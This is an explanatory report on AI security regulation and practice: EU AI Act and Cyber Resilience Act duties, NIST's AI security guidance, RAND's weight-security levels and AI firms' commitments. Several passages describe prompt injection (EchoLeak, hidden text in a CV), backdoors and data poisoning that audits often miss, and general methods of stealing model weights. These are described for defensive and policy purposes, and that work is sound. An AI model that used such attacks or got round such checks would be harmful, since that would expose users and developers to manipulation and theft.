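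| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the high-risk duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

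In December 2026, nobody has to comply with Articles 15, 25 or 26, but the Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models do apply.

A provider that sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model of system without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This rewards early launches and could discourage thorough security redesigns, since a significant change would trigger all the duties at once. The Commission could remove this disincentive by clarifying that security fixes do not count as significant changes.

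The 2026 regulation may also lighten the duties for some products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply to products covered by those laws. Medical devices are among the candidates.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. The main duties fall on the manufacturer. The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, but it may not cover a service that people use only through a website.

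Many of the Cyber Resilience Act's rules are more concrete than Article 15. A manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and generally provide free security updates. It must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time, and tell buyers when support will end. ETSI's standard requires neither the minimum period nor the notice to buyers. A model company may retire a model long before five years have passed, so a software firm that promises five years of support needs a supplier that will match it, or a plan for moving to another model.

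Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours from learning of it to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. These duties cover products already on sale.

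The 24-hour rule would not have applied to EchoLeak, even if the law had been in force and covered Copilot, because Microsoft recorded no exploitation. The duty to fix flaws "without delay" would have mattered more, and a regulator could reasonably have asked why the repair took five months.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is difficult to apply to AI. Read literally, the requirement would exclude any assistant that uses a language model to process outside text, because prompt injection is well known and exploitable. The manufacturer's risk assessment determines how the requirement applies, which leaves some room for a product that limits what an injected instruction can do. ETSI's duty to "withstand" attacks raises the same difficulty, but a manufacturer that breaches the Act may also be fined.

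Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a general framework published on 18 November 2026, with over 30 standards in preparation. ETSI submitted 17 of its draft standards for approval in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*).

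### How one law can satisfy the other

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 regulation copied it into the AI Act to make it more visible. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must show that the product provides the level of protection Article 15 requires. A hiring tool that handles passwords well would therefore still fall short if an applicant could manipulate it with hidden text in a CV.

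This saves the maker of such a tool from proving the same thing twice. It does not cover accuracy, robustness or any of the provider's other duties. It also does not apply to the hospital's assistant if that is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own law.

### The fines

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk duties, including Articles 15, 25 and 26 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
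| AI Act: false or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Cyber Resilience Act: core security and reporting duties | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | €10 million or 2% |
| Cyber Resilience Act: false or misleading information | €5 million or 1% |

The higher figure normally applies. For small and medium-sized companies the AI Act uses the lower one, and the 2026 regulation extended this to somewhat larger firms. A software firm with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face a fine of at most €600,000 for breaching Article 15. Under the Cyber Resilience Act it could in theory be fined up to €15 million, though authorities must consider its size. A public hospital might pay nothing, since each country decides how far to fine its public bodies.

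National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties. The Commission's AI Office handles many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to comply. None of this money compensates people harmed by a security failure, such as a patient whose file has leaked.

### Is "appropriate" too vague to enforce?

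Under the AI Act, a company can be fined €15 million for failing to do what is "appropriate", a word the Act does not define. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity either. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists the strength of a system's cybersecurity among the requirements that must be judged in context rather than answered yes or no. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the provisions and hope their analysis will help those writing the standards.

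The vagueness matters most where providers assess themselves. A provider that wants to sell its product has an incentive to judge its own measures appropriate, and authorities in 27 countries may disagree about whether they were.

Precise rules about AI security, however, go out of date quickly. If lawmakers had written the NSA's discredited advice on diluting poisoned data into Article 15, companies would have to follow it until a new law changed it. A fixed list of attacks would also have missed prompt injection, as the Act's own list does, but the general duty to resist outsiders covers it.

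Regulators can enforce a vague standard. EU data protection law has required "appropriate" security since 2018, and in 2020 Britain's data protection authority fined British Airways £20 million under that law after attackers stole customers' details. Such cases are strongest when a company skipped precautions that everyone in the field considers basic. There is less agreement about which precautions against prompt injection are basic, so an early case under Article 15 would be hard to win unless the provider had done very little.

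Leaving technique to standards is the right approach in principle, because standards organisations can revise a test without a new law. But they have taken more than three years over the first edition, and if revisions are equally slow, prEN 18282 could become as outdated as a statute after it is published. Lawmakers could also have been more precise about matters that don't depend on the state of the art. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a reporting deadline in hours and a support period in years, and new attacks won't make either obsolete. Article 15 of the AI Act could have required providers to repeat their attack tests at least once a year and show customers the results, without prescribing any technique.

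## NIST's guidance: turning security goals into controls for AI

EU authorities will be able to fine a company whose high-risk AI system lacks "appropriate" security, but the AI Act leaves others to define that term. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes detailed guidance but cannot fine anyone.

NIST's security guidance for AI has three layers: outcomes, practices and controls. An outcome is what an organisation should achieve, such as limiting access to authorised people. A practice is something developers do to achieve it, and a control is a specific safeguard that an assessor can check. Each layer adapts an older NIST document on ordinary cybersecurity.

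| Layer | General document | Version for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Practices | Secure Software Development Framework 1.1 | SP 800-218A | Final, July 2024 |
| Controls | SP 800-53 | Control overlays | Concept paper and one outline |

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides from a January meeting, predicts that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for other software. The new documents therefore mostly cover the differences, so an organisation also needs the older ones.

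### Practices for building AI

NIST has finished only the practices, published as *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The document covers collecting data, training, fine-tuning and testing models, and building them into other software, but not deployment or operation. President Biden commissioned it in his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still plans to draw on the document for its overlays.

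NIST's guidance adds six tasks to the general framework for secure software. Two protect training data and model weights from tampering, and another is to monitor how software behaves in the development environment. The other three concern data quality: checking for signs of poisoning, recording where the data came from or that its origin is unknown, and including hostile examples in training and tests. Booth and colleagues also want companies to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version. They recommend allowing only indirect access to model weights and suggest that companies consider preventing all human access.

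Each task has a high, medium or low priority. Protecting weights is a high priority, while giving buyers the means to check a model's integrity is a medium one. But the document is "not a checklist", and companies may adapt or omit items according to risk and cost. Some items would be hard to carry out in full. For example, one high-priority recommendation is to scan all models for backdoors, but the specialised audit described earlier found the poisoned task in only about half of the models it examined.

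Booth and colleagues write for "model producers" (here, the model company), "system producers" (the software firm) and "acquirers" (the hospital). ETSI's standard calls both kinds of producer "developers". Booth and colleagues suggest that the acquirer agree with the producers on who does what and how each will attest that it has done so, but they don't assign tasks to particular roles. A large buyer can probably get such an agreement, but a small hospital may have to accept whatever division the software firm offers, which makes ETSI's fixed roles more useful to it.

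One recommendation is that a company keep track of models it trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict those models to people who may already see the data. The software firm fine-tuned its assistant on clinical notes, which the model might repeat. With that restriction, the firm could not sell the assistant to a second hospital unless it removed patients' details from the notes before training.

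### Outcomes in the Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI, or that faces attackers who use it. It starts from the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, which fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. To each outcome it adds what is different about AI in three areas called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Only Secure is about protecting AI systems. Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attacks that use AI.

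The draft assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. It would help the hospital's security manager find gaps in that programme, but its outcomes do not specify which company has to close them. NIST still listed the Profile as a draft in August 2026, when it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026).

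### Overlays: adapting the control catalogue

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting by adding, changing or removing controls and filling in values the catalogue leaves open. NIST has already published overlays for industrial equipment and high-performance computing. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the project to develop overlays for AI began with workshop participants who wanted help with implementation.

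NIST writes an overlay by describing a use of AI, assessing its risks, choosing and adapting controls to manage them, and looking for risks that existing controls miss. It plans an overview (IR 8605) and four volumes covering five uses.

| Use of AI | Planned volume | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Outline published January 2026; NIST was drafting the volume in April |
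| Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant | IR 8605B | No published draft |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | No published draft |
| A single agent | IR 8605D | No published draft |
| Several agents working together | IR 8605D | No published draft |

The statuses come from slides for an April session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), and from the project's October update. As of April, NIST planned to produce the volumes during 2026 and early 2027.

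Predictive AI, such as a model that estimates which patients will return to hospital, may be a sensible place to try out the method, but the need is greater for generative AI and agents. The hospital's assistant is generative, and it also counts as an agent if it can act in the record system by itself. NIST's volumes for these two kinds of AI don't exist yet. According to the January slides, NIST's own testing centre found a chain of flaws that could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, but the finding shows how urgent the agent volume is.

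In October 2026, NIST renamed its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a hospital that buys a simple prediction tool could easily conclude that COSIS does not apply to the tool. NIST did not change its earlier documents, so anyone looking for the guidance has to search for both names.

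### One goal, from outcome to evidence

Suppose the software firm wants only authorised people to be able to change its fine-tuned model.

The matching outcome in the draft Profile is that only authorised users, services and hardware can access the organisation's assets. In PR.AA-01, the part on identities and credentials, NIST adds that an AI system may need its own account so that the organisation can trace the system's actions. The firm's goal therefore has to cover programs as well as people, because an automated training job can overwrite a model as easily as an engineer can.

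SP 800-218A recommends protecting weights and settings from unauthorised access and modification. To do this, the firm gives each account only the access it needs and stores the weights separately from the training data. It monitors where it stores its models and digitally signs every change. If the risk justifies it, the firm can also require two people to approve a change.

The controls come from SP 800-53. The April slides list 14 of them beside PR.AA-01, including AC-2 on managing accounts and IA-2 on identifying users. These help the firm establish who someone is, but not whether that person may replace a model. For that it needs other SP 800-53 controls, such as AC-6 on least privilege and CM-5 on restricting who can make changes. AC-2 requires the firm to review its accounts but lets it decide how often. An overlay could set the interval, perhaps at one month for accounts that can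 alter weights.

Finally, the firm has to produce evidence. NIST says assessors can reuse SP 800-53A, its existing guide to checking controls. An assessor could check that every account able to alter the model belongs to someone who needs that access, and that each logged change has a matching approval and a valid signature. The assessor could then try to replace the model from an account without permission. If the hospital received the results, it would learn much more from them than from a supplier's statement that access is "restricted".

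The firm could pass all these checks and still sell a model with a backdoor, because an authorised engineer might unknowingly train it on poisoned notes. SP 800-218A has separate tasks for checking data. These are harder to assess because a log can record that an engineer approved a dataset, but can't prove that the dataset was clean. Prompt injection is outside the goal, since a hostile letter can change what the assistant does without changing the model.

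### What participants wanted

NIST reported receiving more than 1,400 comments on the Profile through the January workshop and the written consultation. Participants wanted more examples involving agents, a workbook they could filter, and a version that software can read. They suggested using digital signatures and AI bills of materials to check what suppliers deliver. How to hold anyone accountable for AI security remained an open question.

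They also asked for practical help, especially for small organisations, and for guidance general enough to stay useful as the technology changes. Doing both in one document is hard. NIST's layers are a reasonable answer because the Profile can stay general while the overlays give details that NIST can revise separately. But until the overlays exist, small organisations have only the general guidance.

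The finished overlays may not suit small organisations. In January, NIST assumed that users had already implemented its "moderate" baseline, a long list of controls from SP 800-53, and asked participants whether this was a good starting point. The April version of the method no longer named that baseline, but still assumed that the organisation had chosen its controls and had a process for assessing them. A federal agency will have done this, but a software firm with 20 employees may never have read SP 800-53.

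The draft Profile gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of its three areas, and these priorities were a main subject in April. Commenters found the method unclear and asked for better definitions, different terms or an extra level. NIST preferred to remove the priorities, arguing that they would quickly go out of date and that organisations could set their own from the accompanying explanations. Removing them would be a mistake. NIST itself said in January that security chiefs already had as much work as they could handle and "could benefit from prioritization". Priorities that NIST revised every year would help a small hospital more than having none.

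Commenters also found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous, and organisations may already define "standard practices" differently. The draft used the phrase where it had nothing specific to AI to add. NIST proposed saying instead that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. This mostly changes the wording, because under NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase, an organisation's existing cybersecurity programme is still sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk.

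### Whom the guidance binds

NIST wrote SP 800-218A under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which governs the security of federal agencies' systems, including those that contractors run for them. National security systems have their own rules. Other organisations may use the document voluntarily.

Federal agencies already have to select SP 800-53 controls for their systems and assess them. If the hospital belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, it would need such controls around the assistant now, even without a finished AI overlay, and would pass many of them on to the software firm by contract. Companies that sell cloud services to agencies have to meet controls from the same catalogue through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for those services.

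A private hospital could write the same controls into its contract. Merely naming SP 800-218A would achieve little, because the firm may omit whatever it considers unsuitable. The contract should list the tasks the hospital wants and the evidence it expects for each.

### Does the evidence come too late?

Batzolis and colleagues argue that rules for AI require most of their evidence around release and deployment, after developers have made the decisions that matter most for security. They compared NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance on AI risks of all kinds, and the EU AI Act is law. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI, and they can seek certification against it.

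The team first divided the life of a language model into 32 stages, drawing on published research and existing frameworks. They started a new stage wherever the likely attackers, the exposed material or the means of access changed enough to matter. For example, they separated training on sample answers from training on people's preferences between answers, because a corrupt data curator could poison the samples and a corrupt evaluator could poison the preferences. They grouped the stages into four layers: data, model, distribution and application.

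They then assigned provisions from the three documents to these layers and classified each as shaping a decision or producing evidence. In the data and model layers, 10 of 11 provisions shaped decisions. All 22 provisions that apply from the model's release onwards produced evidence. A company could therefore have its paperwork in order at release even if no outsider had checked how it chose its training data. The hospital at the end of the chain would be responsible for how it used the assistant but unable to see those choices.

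The worry is reasonable, but the numbers add little support. The 33 provisions come from a table that Batzolis and colleagues call a representative excerpt, and they describe the mapping as interpretive. The two categories also made the result likely in advance. The paper's examples of decisions are choosing data, choosing how to align a model and setting limits on its capabilities, which all happen early. Its examples of evidence include logging and incident reporting, which can hardly happen before a system is running.

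The count of ten also conflicts with the team's own description of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models as producing evidence. Two of those duties are among the 11 early provisions, so at most nine can be shaping decisions. The team also goes too far in calling enforcement "absent" from the early stages, because the AI Act's fines for high-risk systems will cover its rules on training data too, although those rules do not apply yet.

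Whether early decisions matter most depends on the attack. They probably do for a backdoor, which can survive later training. In EchoLeak, the decisive faults were in a link filter and a browser rule that Microsoft had built around a finished model. A hospital that gives its assistant too much access makes a serious security decision at installation.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that these three documents provide for little outside checking of what developers do before release. SP 800-218A, which Batzolis and colleagues did not map, could help because it suggests that developers keep records as they work, including attestations of the training data's origin and integrity. But developers do not have to show those records to anyone outside the company unless a customer's contract requires it.

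## RAND's five security levels for model weights, and what AI companies have adopted

Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's guidance specifies which attackers a developer should be able to stop from stealing its model weights, and protections that keep out a hobbyist may not stop an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. The levels are voluntary, and the report says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but some leading AI companies now refer to them in their own policies.

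### Why weights need separate protection

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A rival needs computers, data and engineering knowledge to reproduce such a model, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and noted that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

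Another reason, according to Google DeepMind (2025), is that anyone with access to the weights can remove most of a model's safeguards. This mattered less when models could do little harm. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the main worry was what models would be able to do within two years.

Weights are also easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data is public. But the weights of a leading model already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, and few employees need to read them directly.

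The levels deal only with theft and don't cover models that anyone may download. They also leave out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so a company at the highest level could still sell an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak.

### From 38 attacks to five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at AI companies and government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others rely on people or physical access, such as bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, breaking in with weapons, or plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods on real systems.

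The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. For each class, the experts estimated how likely a single operation using each method was to succeed, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method goes into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals can easily overlook them.

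| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; access only for those who need it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, on servers only; a search for stray copies; outside testing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No direct reading of weights; two people to approve sensitive code; background checks |
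| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption in use; no phones or laptops near the machines |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; very few trusted suppliers; protection equal to that for US top-secret material |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Level 3 also requires two independent layers of defence, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others failed. The number of layers rises because states keep collections of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and any one of these flaws might defeat a layer.

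The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore an informed compromise, and they are hard to test because the states that could test them keep their methods secret.

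In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". Companies would need equipment that did not yet exist, and probably help from national security agencies. RAND defines a level 5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, narrower access

An attacker can steal a model if a researcher has left a copy on an ordinary server, however well the company guards its data centre. From level 2, security staff must therefore prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. At level 3, the weights stay in a few central places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

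RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access at level 3. Up to 20 people may copy the weights, 50 may work freely with them on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code on them if the system limits how much data comes out. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

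Everyone else uses an interface, a piece of software that passes questions to the model and returns answers without revealing the weights. A secure interface is hard to design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets a program copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. Many common tools for debugging models or studying how they work inside need full access to the weights, which breaks the level 3 rules. Better security would therefore hinder, among others, safety researchers who need to look inside a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

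Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the weights during use by decrypting them only inside a sealed part of the chip, which runs approved code and releases nothing except the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the hardware.

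These measures suit large companies. Level 3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people, so a 20-person software firm like the hospital's supplier would have to more than double its staff. The firm could and should still do most of what level 2 requires.

### How slowly a terabyte can leave

The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal. An intruder can copy a terabyte of weights in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If the equipment lets out only one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, which gives the company much more time to notice.

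A thief doesn't need to copy the full weights. Rounding each weight to four bits makes the file much smaller, and the model still works fairly well. Part of some models may also be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth the size of the full weights.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to copy a useful tenth |
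|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| 5% of the file a year (suggested at level 4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (one option at level 3) | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND's suggested limits are inconsistent. Alongside the 1% limit, RAND gives the example of 50 researchers who may each take out one gigabyte a month. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take a tenth of the model, enough to be useful, in two months. A cap on the total is therefore safer than a quota for each person.

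A cap on outgoing data is hard to apply to a model that serves the public. If a million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, the company sends out about six gigabytes of text daily before compression, while the level 4 limit for a one-terabyte model would be about 137 megabytes. This may explain why experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Caps make sense for research machines, where little data needs to leave. For a public service, the company has to depend more on a narrow interface and on monitoring. Even a strict cap would not prevent distillation.

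### Later work on the highest level

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, describes a plan to simulate an isolated network at very small scale and find out how much such a network would slow researchers down. By May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. It had not focused on the matching physical security, and its update gave no figure for lost productivity. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". These steps are progress, but they fall well short of a level 5 system.

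Isolation also does little to protect secrets that people can remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to the techniques behind AI models and lists 44 ways to steal those techniques. An employee can reveal some techniques in a short conversation. A rival who learns a better training method still has to pay for training, but may no longer need to steal the weights.

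### Locking weights to approved hardware

Some customers want to run a model on their own computers. The hospital might insist on this to keep patient records in the building. The model company would then have to hand over its weights and could rely only on the contract to stop the hospital from copying them.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released in 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, is meant to give the model company technical control as well. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the procedure. The hospital receives encrypted weights, and its server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key. The server's chips return signed evidence of what hardware and software are running, tied to that challenge so that nobody can reuse an old answer. If the signatures are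 valid and unrevoked, and the evidence meets the model company's conditions, the broker sends a key that only that server can use. The model company can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the server in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the logic works, but not that a particular hospital's server is secure.

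A more basic limit is that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the signing key from a chip. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. The standard could stop a careless customer or a dishonest employee from copying a model, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a state that can keep the server in a laboratory for a month.

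### What Anthropic promises

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of model weights, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not have those safeguards ready in time.

Anthropic's third set of safeguards, ASL-3, covers fewer kinds of attackers than RAND's level 3, despite the similar name. Anthropic says that on 14 May 2025 it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, it activated ASL-3 for the first time. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3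 without reaching level 3.

The policy changed more in February 2026, when Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But Anthropic does not commit to reaching level 4 unless it can be confident its competitors are also following the recommendations. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, monitor its internal development closely and pursue ambitious security research.

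Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause, but a weaker reason not to commit to stronger security. A company that secures its own weights prevents the theft of its own model, whatever its rivals do. The argument holds only if a thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere, so it is weakest for the company with the best model. Security does slow research, though, and if a company fell far behind, its models would eventually be of little value to a thief.

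For now, Anthropic hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete most of a list of major security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, it says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the points at which it recommends level 4 for the industry, so level 4 could be needed before Anthropic finishes the improvements.

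Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The decision shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay to improve security without waiting for competitors. It also means that in November the company considered its existing security inadequate for its next model.

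### What the other companies promise

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the framework raises the standard for models open to dangerous misuse to "Security Level 2+". This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. RAND puts those attackers in level 3, so a buyer or regulator would need the full list of measures to judge how close "2+" comes to level 3. The commentary approves of the higher standard, but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

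The 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, requires security controls for models with "High" capability in biology, cyber attack or AI self-improvement. But as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the next threshold, "Critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its coming model Astra might have reached that threshold for cyber attack, and that the company was rewriting the framework. It would have been better to settle the security requirements before building a model that might need them.

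For Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring wherever the model acts as an agent, including in training, and promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that test it. Weak security at a testing organisation can undo much of a developer's work to protect a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about regulatory duties, also has a section on security. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models lists its own measures for protecting weights.

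*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Meta among 12 developers with such policies. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect models with critical risks from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The promise is hard to enforce because Meta decides what is commercially practicable.

### What outsiders have checked

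There is little outside evidence of what AI companies have adopted. In 2026, even RAND could say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels for protecting techniques.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review covered the automation of research, not the protection of weights, but it shows that an outsider with access may judge a report differently from the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also demand an outside review of such reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

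Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since a full account would help an attacker, but they could reveal more than they do. The critique of OpenAI's framework suggests statements such as "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed". It also recommends that OpenAI name the attackers it expects to withstand and share its record of security incidents, which the company had declined to do. An outside tester could confirm that a company meets a RAND level without publishing the details of its defences.

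### Who has taken weights and secrets so far

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. Nobody had to break into Meta's computers. Barring direct access to the weights would have prevented the leak, but it would also have defeated the purpose of giving researchers the model. Hardware locks might help in such cases if researchers can still do their work with the locks in place.

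Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had released a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. People were soon using that version, which supports the advice to assume that a thief needs much less than the full file.

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole technical secrets rather than weights. According to US prosecutors, Ding spent about a year copying text from confidential files about Google's chips and data centres into a notes program on a work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A limit designed to stop a terabyte of data from leaving would hardly have hindered the theft of a few hundred documents.

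In each of these cases, someone misused access that a company had given them, which did not require the skills of a leading intelligence agency. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and its report calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. Google DeepMind was therefore right to add insiders to its standard, and Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders left an important gap. Anthropic's plan to monitor all critical AI development by January 2027 should narrow that gap, because it covers employees as well as AI models.

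But the public record is a poor guide to state theft, because an agency that steals weights, unlike someone who leaks them on a forum, has every reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Large technology companies have also lost secrets to outsiders. Attackers compromised Google's trade secrets in Operation Aurora, which began with targeted phishing, and the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. A company with a dangerous model should protect against insiders first, but the lack of a known state theft is not a good reason to stop at level 3.

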